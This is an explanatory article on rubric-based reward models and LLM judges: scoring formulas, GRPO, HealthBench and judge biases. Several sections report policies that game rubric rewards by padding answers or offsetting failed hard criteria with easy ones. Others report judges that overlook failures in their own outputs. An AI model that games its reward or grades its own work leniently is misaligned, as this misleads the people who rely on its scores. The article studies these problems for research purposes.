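# Rubric-based grading for reward models on text and multimodal outputs

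## Reward models, judges and rubrics

A rubric-based reward model grades an AI system's output against a written list of criteria. If a user asks for a four-day travel plan on a small budget, the list might include "covers all four days" and "keeps the total under 400 euros". The reward model checks each item and combines the results into a single score. Developers use these scores to compare AI models and, since 2025, to train them. Most of the work concerns models that write text, though some newer work covers models that produce images, video or sound.

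Training here means reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs. A reward model or a program gives each output a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring kinds of output more often. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running generated code against a set of tests. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

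No short program can grade a eulogy or a research report. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, points out that a good report covers the question, draws on reliable sources, keeps its facts consistent and reads clearly. Many different reports could do all of that. Comparing the output with a reference answer does not help much either. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered the older metrics that measure similarity to a reference text ineffective for open-ended questions.

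People can grade such work, but not at the volume that training requires. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a mathematics model on a pool of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs per question, so one full pass would produce more than nine million outputs to grade. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a preference label at a dollar or more from a human and below one cent from a strong language model. Training on open-ended tasks therefore needs an automatic evaluator, and developers either fit one to human choices or prompt an existing model to grade.

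### Scalar reward models

The older approach is to fit a reward model to human preferences. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, creating a preference pair. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and train the whole model to give the preferred output the higher number. The result is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number without an explanation.

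The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 2.0 and output B a score of 0.5. The formula converts the gap of 1.5 into an 82% chance that a person would pick A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.70, and training narrows the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, whereas a rubric score can at least mean, for example, that the output met eight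 of ten criteria.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model's fitted score depends on who the annotators were and on how the developers sampled and modelled their choices, so pooling comparisons from many annotators does not recover a neutral "human preference". If half the annotators prefer a short answer and half prefer a long one, the best-fitting scores for the two answers are equal, even though no annotator judged them equally good.

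A scalar reward model gives no reasons for its scores, which causes problems in practice. Nobody can tell from its parameters what it rewards, or remove one criterion and keep the rest. Such models also tend to rely on surface features. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the things that preference-trained reward models overfit.

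### Judges and their biases

A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate outputs, so it needs no preference pairs. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to be impartial, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, briefly explain its comparison, and then pick a winner or call a tie. For images, the judge is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text.

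That prompt is an example of pairwise grading, in which the judge sees two outputs and chooses between them. In pointwise grading, the judge sees one output and gives it a score. Pairwise grading can require many more judgments, since 16 outputs make 120 possible pairs but need only 16 separate scores. Pointwise grading may miss a subtle difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But it gives each output a number directly, which most training algorithms need. Either kind can include a reference answer. In 2023, this helped GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade maths answers. GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem when asked separately, yet be misled by other models' answers into misjudging them.

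A judge can also label the training data for a scalar reward model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, the developers trained a scalar reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of human annotators.

Lambert offers a rule of thumb for such substitutions: human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and data from models is the reverse. The difference matters for training. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. A systematic error does not, and a policy under training can learn to exploit it. Four such errors come up again and again:

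- Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. In one case from 2023, GPT-4 called GPT-3.5's answer the more detailed of two when it came first, then picked the other answer once the order changed.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer outputs whatever their quality. A judge with this bias ranks a list of five points below the same list with a reworded copy of all five points in front.
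- Style bias is a tendency to reward manner over content. A wrong date in a confident tone beats the right date with "I think" before it.
- Self-preference bias is a tendency to overrate the judge's own outputs or those of its model family. Of two equally good summaries, the judge picks the one that it wrote.

The last of these, which Zheng and colleagues called self-enhancement bias, is the hardest to establish. They saw signs of it but could not confirm it, because their data were limited and it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) focuses on this bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias in vision-language judges too.

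In pairwise grading, evaluators can counter position bias by running the judge twice, swapping the order of the outputs the second time, and counting a win only if the same output wins both times. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a judge from a different model family to counter self-preference, and lists rubric-based scoring as a remedy for style bias.

### What a rubric contains

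The term "rubric" comes from education, where it means a scoring guide that lists which aspects of an answer to assess and describes strong and weak work on each. In AI research, a rubric is a set of criteria, each with a plain-language description and often a weight for its importance. The judge marks each criterion separately as met or unmet, or grades it on a short scale. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on models that search the web and write long answers, uses 0, 0.5 and 1. A formula then combines the marks into a single score.

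Lambert reprints an example for a text prompt. The user writes as a museum curator and wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period. The rubric has ten criteria with two levels of priority, "hard rule" and "principle". In shortened form, five of them are:

- The response names exactly five distinct artifacts (hard rule).
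- Each artifact comes from a different culture and period (hard rule).
- Each has a brief description of its historical significance (hard rule).
- The response leaves out irrelevant detail (principle).
- The language is informative and engaging (principle).

Rubrics for images look much the same. A rubric for the prompt "three pigeons sitting on a red bicycle beside a blue door" could have five criteria: the picture shows exactly three pigeons, all three sit on the bicycle, the bicycle is red, the door is blue, and the bicycle has a plausible shape. In *RubricRL* (2025), a method for training image generators, a vision-language judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the reward is the average. A picture that meets every criterion except the blue door would score 0.8.

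These criteria differ a good deal in how much discretion they leave the judge. Counting artifacts leaves little, while "engaging" leaves nearly as much as asking for an overall impression. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this difference with a three-grade scale. A holistic rubric calls for one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements. They also want criteria to be independent of one another and reproducibly checkable, a standard that "engaging" does not obviously meet.

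A rubric sets the standard, and a judge applies it. A different judge can use the same rubric, and a person can delete a criterion or change a weight without retraining anything. In the simplest case, a rubric-based reward model is a judge with a rubric and a rule for adding up the marks. Experts can write the rubric, or a model called a rubric generator can. The generator may also serve as the judge. A rubric may cover a whole task, such as all medical questions, or it may be instance-specific, which means it is written for a single prompt, as the museum rubric is.

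Qualities missing from the rubric go unrewarded. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a missing or irrelevant criterion can make the final reward misleading even when the judge's written feedback is fluent. The museum rubric has such a gap. None of its hard rules requires the artifacts to exist, so a response could satisfy them all with good descriptions of five made-up artifacts. Only one of the principles mentions accuracy, and only in passing.

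### How scores train the policy

Much of the work on rubrics as rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another. Suppose the policy writes four answers and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. It then makes answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable, in proportion to the values. If all four answers score 0.9, every value is zero and the scores don't change the policy. Because of the division, scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce the same four values as the first set, so a gap of 0.02, which may just be judge error, changes the policy as much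 as a gap of 0.2. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division, but it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two outputs succeed.

### A short history

Preference-trained reward models came first. Lambert's main reference point is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained software agents on Atari games using human choices between recorded clips of play. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT, whose release at the end of 2022 made the method famous. In the same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI already used a language model as a judge, which chose between two answers based on a written principle, something close to a one-item rubric.

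Prompted judges began to spread in 2023. Zheng and colleagues carried out the first systematic study and found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judges they tested, including GPT-4 and the first Claude, are now several generations old and their exact failures are out of date, but the kinds of bias the study named still occur, as the *MM-JudgeBias* results from April 2026 show.

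Rubrics became training rewards in 2025. Verifiable rewards had worked well in mathematics and code, and researchers wanted something similar for tasks without a checkable answer. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, already graded models against criteria written by physicians. In July, Gunjal and colleagues used instance-specific rubrics in GRPO training for medicine and science. By November, *DR Tulu* had done the same for long research answers and *RubricRL* for images. Chen and colleagues see a further phase beginning in 2026, in which models write and revise rubrics during their own training. They also cite work that found machine-written rubrics were substantially worse and judges applied them less consistently.

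## How a rubric becomes a score

A parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-year-old with a fever. A rubric for that prompt might have these five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | 5 |
| Explains how to dose paracetamol by the child's weight | 3 |
| Asks how long the fever has lasted | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 1 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 |

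The last one is a negative criterion, or pitfall. It describes something a response should not do, so meeting it costs points. (Aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children.)

A judge checks two responses. Response A lists the warning signs, explains the dose and uses plain language, but never asks how long the fever has lasted. It earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points. Response B meets all four positive criteria but loses 4 points for suggesting aspirin, so it earns 12 − 4 = 8. Dividing by 12, the sum of the positive weights, gives A a score of 0.75 and B 0.67. The training algorithm receives only these two numbers. If A and B made up the whole group, GRPO would push the policy towards A and away from B.

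Which response scores higher depends on the pitfall's weight. At −3, the two responses tie. At −2, response B scores 10/12, or 0.83, and training favours it even though it recommends aspirin. The responses and the judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases. B scores lower than A only if the penalty for recommending aspirin is larger than the 3 points A lost by not asking a question, and whoever sets the weights may never have compared the two.

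### The weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues write the reward for a response ŷ to a prompt x as

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The division puts rewards on the same scale for short and long rubrics.

When a rubric has a single criterion of weight 1, the fraction reduces to c₁. If a program, rather than a judge, computes c₁ by comparing the response with a known answer, the score is the verifiable reward that developers use for mathematics and code.

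A single rubric can also combine the two kinds of check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. A judge handles the remaining criteria. The extracting model never sees the target, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the response.

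Negative weights do not fit this formula. With −4 in the denominator, the fever rubric's weights add up to 8, and response A scores 9/8, above the intended maximum of 1. This can be fixed by leaving negative weights out of the denominator, as in the example above. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them positive weights. The aspirin criterion becomes "does not recommend aspirin", worth 4 points out of 16, and the scores become 0.81 for A and 0.75 for B. Every response's new score is 0.75 times the old one plus 0.25. GRPO's rescaling within each group cancels this change, so training is unaffected.

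The choice between negative and positive phrasing starts to matter when developers set negative totals to zero, as in the version of the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how rubric scores go wrong in training. With the negative phrasing, a reply that only recommends aspirin then scores 0, the same as a harmless reply that meets no criterion. With the positive phrasing, the harmless reply scores 0.25 and the dangerous one scores 0.

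A criterion's wording also has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues print a science rubric in which a pitfall with a weight of −1 begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume". A judge that takes this literally will mark a correct answer as meeting the criterion, and the sum will deduct a point. Their weighted-sum training, however, used a fixed weight for each label instead of the printed numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for a pitfall.

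### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this kind of scoring on a large scale with human-written rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to a comparison in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Language models generated most of the conversations, but physicians wrote the criteria. Few developers could repeat that work for every new task, since it involved 262 physicians from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025) and took 11 months (*Health-SCORE*, 2026).

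Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that adds 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in the part of HealthBench that the paper uses have negative points.

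The standard grader is GPT-4.1, which marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the rest of the calculation. Each conversation's score is the total points for all met criteria, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive points. A conversation can therefore score below zero and pull down the average, which counts every conversation equally however many criteria it has. Only this average is set to zero if it is negative.

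Physicians do not always agree on whether a response meets a criterion. In a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (0.71 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

HealthBench also sorts its criteria into five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Scores for each group let a user distinguish failings that the total combines. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Most of the loss came from omissions, but where the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

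### Checking the criteria

A judge can grade one criterion per call or read the whole rubric at once and return a list of verdicts. The usual argument for separate calls is that they reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. However, they require many more calls. The training runs of Gunjal and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, so separate calls would take 120 per prompt instead of 16.

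In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared grading each criterion in a separate call with grading the whole rubric in one call. They tested three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on about 5,000 criterion checks with human labels. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because most of the cost came from the judges' reasoning and explanations, which they write for each criterion either way. Accuracy hardly changed, with a clear difference in only four of 27 comparisons. Reading the whole rubric raised two judges' accuracy by about six points on essays by language learners, but lowered one judge's by 5.3 points on long answers and another's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. The halo effect therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy much here, although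 it could still push a judge's errors on different criteria in the same direction, which average accuracy would not reveal.

The next choice is between binary and graded marks. Suppose response A gives the paracetamol dose but not how many doses a day are safe. A lenient binary judge gives it all 3 points, for a total of 0.75, which is above B's 0.67. A strict one gives it none, and its total drops to 0.50. Half credit gives 0.63, which is also below B. A graded scale preserves more information about borderline cases, but judges have to decide what half-meeting a criterion means, and they can disagree.

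Coarse marks also produce ties, and a group of tied responses gives GRPO no training signal. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that if a policy has a 10% success rate on a prompt, there is a 43% chance that eight attempts all get the same pass-or-fail reward. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using two different rewards. One was binary and checked whether an answer appeared in the top three results. The other blended a finer measure of the search results with four rubric criteria graded 0, 1 or 2. The blend gave differing scores in 44% of groups, against 6.5% for the binary reward, and improved the search results by up to 6%. This is good evidence for a finer total but weaker evidence for graded criteria, because the two rewards differed in much more than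 the grading, and a sum of ten binary criteria is already fairly fine.

Developers can get finer scores from a judge by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of reading only its answer. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, using Mistral-7B, a small open model, on data with a true label for every criterion. The summed continuous scores put all the responses in a group in the right order for 75% of groups. When the scores were rounded to yes or no, this fell to 31%, because rounding creates many ties and a tie between unequal responses counted as a mistake.

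Continuous scores can give some criteria more influence than others even when their weights are equal. If a judge has high confidence about plain language and low confidence about warning signs, its scores will differ widely between passing and failing responses on the first criterion and only slightly on the second. Plain language will then have more influence on the total. Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same average difference between passing and failing. This lowered the share of correctly ordered groups from 75% to 70%, even with the true labels to guide the rescaling, partly because it magnified the noise in the low-confidence judgments. Limiting extreme differences between responses on any one criterion worked better.

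All of these designs are pointwise. A judge could instead compare two responses using the rubric and choose between them, either overall or on each criterion. If both responses list warning signs but one list is much better, binary pointwise marks would tie, while a direct comparison can pick the better one. But comparing pairs takes many more judgments, and the developer still has to convert the wins into a reward for each response. Fan and colleagues describe an intermediate method, RLVR², that ranks the responses on each criterion, ignores the size of the gaps between them, and converts the rankings back into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

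### Adding up the marks, or leaving it to the judge

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge sees the response and the full rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. This takes one call per response and needs no exact weights. But it loses much of what made rubrics attractive, because there is no record of which criteria the response met, and nobody can change a weight and recompute the rating.

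They compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, separately on roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt with a reference answer in view, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The medical test was a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The first version of the paper gives these results, with ranges covering the two rubric writers:

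| Reward used in training | HealthBench sample | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained base model) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Four generic criteria, weighted sum | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Instance-specific rubric, weighted sum | 25.6–29.8% | 30.3–33.3% |
| Instance-specific rubric, overall rating | 31.1–31.9% | 36.6–38.6% |

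The best rubric reward beat the plain rating by a relative 28% on the medical test and 13% on the science test. A later version of the paper reports gains of 31% and 7%. The science result is uncertain because the best model's accuracy varied by about four points between repeated runs, nearly as much as its lead.

On the medical test, the generic criteria were no better than no rubric, so the benefit came from criteria specific to the prompt. A judge that only compared responses with the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubric, and the rubrics were drawn from those answers. Much of the gain may therefore come from the information in the reference answers. In a separate experiment, rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to the reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% for those it wrote without access.

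Rubrics did help weak judges. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with judges of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% without a rubric and 26.7% with one. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the rubric made almost no difference (24.9% and 25.0%).

The overall rating beat the weighted sum on both tests and with both rubric writers. Gunjal and colleagues think a judge can adapt the balance between criteria to each prompt, which fixed weights cannot do. Their other tests suggest that importance labels and pitfalls matter little under an overall rating. Removing the labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. They suspect the pitfalls made no difference because models are poor at guessing which mistakes a response will contain. Keeping only the essential criteria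 lowered the score to 34.9%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a more controlled comparison because it changes only how the criteria are combined, not their wording. Its medical experiments trained Qwen3-4B and measured its scores on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

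| Reward used in training | Conversation-specific criteria | Physician-agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups that count only if every criterion holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |

The overall rating did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but on the second, every trained model scored well below the untrained one. In science, the overall rating had only a small advantage, recovering at most about three points of the loss.

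According to the paper, this happens because easy criteria can make up for a hard one in a sum. In the fever example, a response that leaves out the warning signs but meets the other three positive criteria still earns 7/12, or 0.58. A policy that cannot reliably identify an emergency can collect points by adding questions and dosing advice. Reweighting the criteria did not solve this. The model trained with new weights scored 25.3 on the physician-agreed criteria, about the same as before.

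Several methods keep separate verdicts but limit this kind of trade. Grouping, the last row of the table, awards a group's combined weight only when the response meets every criterion in the group. Yu and colleagues label some criteria essential and set the reward to zero if a response fails any of them, so the response that omits warning signs would score zero. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others and adjusts the marks accordingly. Without this adjustment, a response can earn points for a sensible follow-up to a wrong diagnosis.

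*ClinConsensus* uses a threshold instead. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria, and a response that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. Answers written by physicians met ten on average. Above the threshold, credit rises in equal steps, so meeting 15 criteria earns 29% instead of 50%. The 11 models tested met between 40% and 52% of the criteria on average, but scored 18% to 33% under this rule.

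Strict rules like these are easier to justify for a benchmark than for training. If every response in a group fails an essential criterion, all of them score zero and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing unit, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards for every response.

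## Which evaluator biases rubrics reduce in text, and which remain

In the fever example, a judge with a length or style bias might prefer a page of headings and confident advice that omits the warning signs over four plain lines that list them. A rubric could prevent this in several ways. The criteria are set before the judge reads either reply, so it cannot choose them to justify a reply it already prefers. With a narrow yes-or-no criterion, the judge decides "whether" rather than "how much", as Chen and colleagues put it, and a confident tone has little bearing on whether a reply lists the warning signs. Under a weighted sum, listing those signs is worth 5 points in every reply, whereas a judge without a rubric can let accuracy decide one comparison and friendliness the next. A judge that grades each reply alone also cannot favour one because it appears first or second.

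Awarding points only once per criterion protects only partly against length bias, even in theory. A reply that gives the same dosing advice three times earns its 3 points once, so repetition doesn't raise the score. But a longer reply has more chances to meet criteria. Unless some criterion penalises padding, covering everything is the safest way to score high.

### Length and style

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 hard preference pairs filtered from existing datasets. Each pair met at least one of three conditions: the prompt made several demands at once, flawed reasoning lay behind a plausible final answer, or the worse response looked better (it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone). Some pairs therefore have none of these misleading surface features.

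For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six criteria. The judges then picked a winner in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the expert rubric. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Expert rubric |
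|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so something in these pairs drew them towards the wrong response. This was partly by design, since the filters favoured pairs that would mislead a judge that relies on superficial features.

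DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy rose by 19 points when it wrote its own rubric, but the other six judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points. Some of these gains may come from reasoning before the verdict rather than from the rubric, because the judges gave a verdict straight away in the no-rubric condition but worked through criteria first in the other two. Reasoning alone does not seem to be enough, though, because three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging scored between 44.6% and 50.7% on the same pairs.

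Expert rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The judge and the procedure stayed the same, so the difference comes from the criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that five rubric-writing methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria the methods produced matched nothing in the expert rubric. Some of these extra criteria may be reasonable, since the experts deliberately left out anything inessential, but each one gives the judge something to grade other than the main point.

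In one benchmark prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The expert rubric requires a response to ask for the missing rate, while the model-written rubric checks the arithmetic. Under the model-written rubric, a response that assumed a 3% rate passed, and one that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number. In another case, a user wanted code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of a different database, MongoDB. The experts wanted the response to admit that this is unrealistic and state which queries it covers. The model-written rubric instead required particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, and the judge rejected the honest response as incomplete. Criteria like these led to the wrong verdict even though they are narrow and the model wrote them before seeing any response.

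The accuracy gap between model-written and expert rubrics was widest on safety prompts, where models often failed to write a criterion requiring a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 25% of these response pairs with its own rubrics and in 91% with expert rubrics.

More computation did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, and asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about a point at most. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen expert criteria, compared with 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

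Even with expert rubrics, the judges got at least one pair in seven wrong. In one pair, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with something that was not in the rubric. These judges read the rubric and then chose a winner directly, so the criteria had no fixed weights. A weighted sum might have avoided the first mistake, but it would have left the second pair tied.

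The main results show that good criteria help a lot on hard pairs, but not how much of the improvement comes from reducing length or style bias, because they break accuracy down by subject area rather than by type of misleading feature.

Researchers at Meta came closer to isolating style in a September 2026 blog post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI*. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of several published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. Early replacements were two to three times as long as the originals, so the researchers told the models to stay within about 15% of the original length. Judges then compared each replacement with the expert's original in both orders, and preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending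 on which model wrote and which judged. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge, so self-preference may explain part of this result.

A standard rubric made the grading worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise authors for deliberate omissions. An untrained model would often turn an introduction into a summary of the whole paper, which scores well on a checklist of topics. GPT-5.6 is also newer than any judge in the table above, so model-written criteria were still a problem in the autumn.

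To fix this, Meta's researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics scored the experts' sections above the models'. In a preliminary check with 52 sections, they used eight papers for the revisions and held back five for validation. Over seven rounds, the experts' average lead on the held-back papers rose from −4.2 to +2.76, turning positive in the fourth round. The revised instructions therefore worked on papers not used to revise them, though five papers is very few.

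This procedure treats the expert's section as better by definition. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from Meta that includes the method, describes the rubrics as "aligned with human experts", meaning aligned with what the experts wrote, not with what readers preferred. The blog post's human evidence is 38 judgements, 18 of them by the researchers on sections of their own papers. All 38 compare a writer trained on the new rubrics with the same model before training, so none compares an AI-written section with an expert's. People preferred the trained writer 16 times to 2 on paper sections and 19 times to 1 on stories. It is reasonable to assume that published authors write better introductions than a language model does, but a rubric that merely picked up on signs of human authorship would have passed the same test.

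### Self-preference

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective enough for a program to check. The study used 12 models as both writers and judges.

A high score for its own work does not prove that a judge is biased. The work may be good, or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that an output really failed, count how often the judge passed it anyway, and compare two rates:

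$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{wrongful pass rate on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average wrongful pass rate on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

"Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook a failure when the output is its own.

They calculated the ratio on two benchmarks where a program can check whether a response meets each criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1 on it, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and each criterion was whether the code passes one of its 5,685 tests. Eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. Six of these were between 1.2 and 2.2, GPT-OSS-120B reached 6.0, and GPT-5 reached 20.2.

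GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own code failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. The unrelated models' code failed 17,722 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 252. Its rate of wrong passes averaged 1.9% per unrelated model, so the rate for its own code was about 20 times that. The 128 mistakes barely lower its overall accuracy because GPT-5's code rarely fails a test, and they make up only 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave on the 12 models.

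A ratio of 20 can still mean a small increase in score. GPT-5's code actually passed 94% of the tests, and 128 undeserved passes would raise its score to about 96%. An unrelated model that failed 1,000 tests would gain around 19 undeserved passes, or 0.3 percentage points. A two-point advantage is small, but it could decide which of two leading models ranks higher.

A strong model's bugs may be hard for any judge to spot, which would raise the ratio even without favouritism. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio dropped to 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, with wide margins of error. Difficulty therefore seems to explain part of the ratio of 20, but not all.

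The rest is harder to explain. Judges may be favoring code they recognize as their own. When nine open-weight judges had to guess whether they had written a piece of code, their combined ratio was 1.88 on outputs they identified as their own and 0.72 on the others. A model that misread the problem when writing the code may also misread it when grading. Either explanation would help account for GPT-5's leniency toward the related model GPT-OSS-120B, whose failures it overlooked about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. The bias also seems stronger on long outputs. Across all 12 judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of their own outputs and 5.3 for the longest quarter.

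More reasoning did not remove the bias. On IFEval, increasing Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reasoning effort from default to high raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63.

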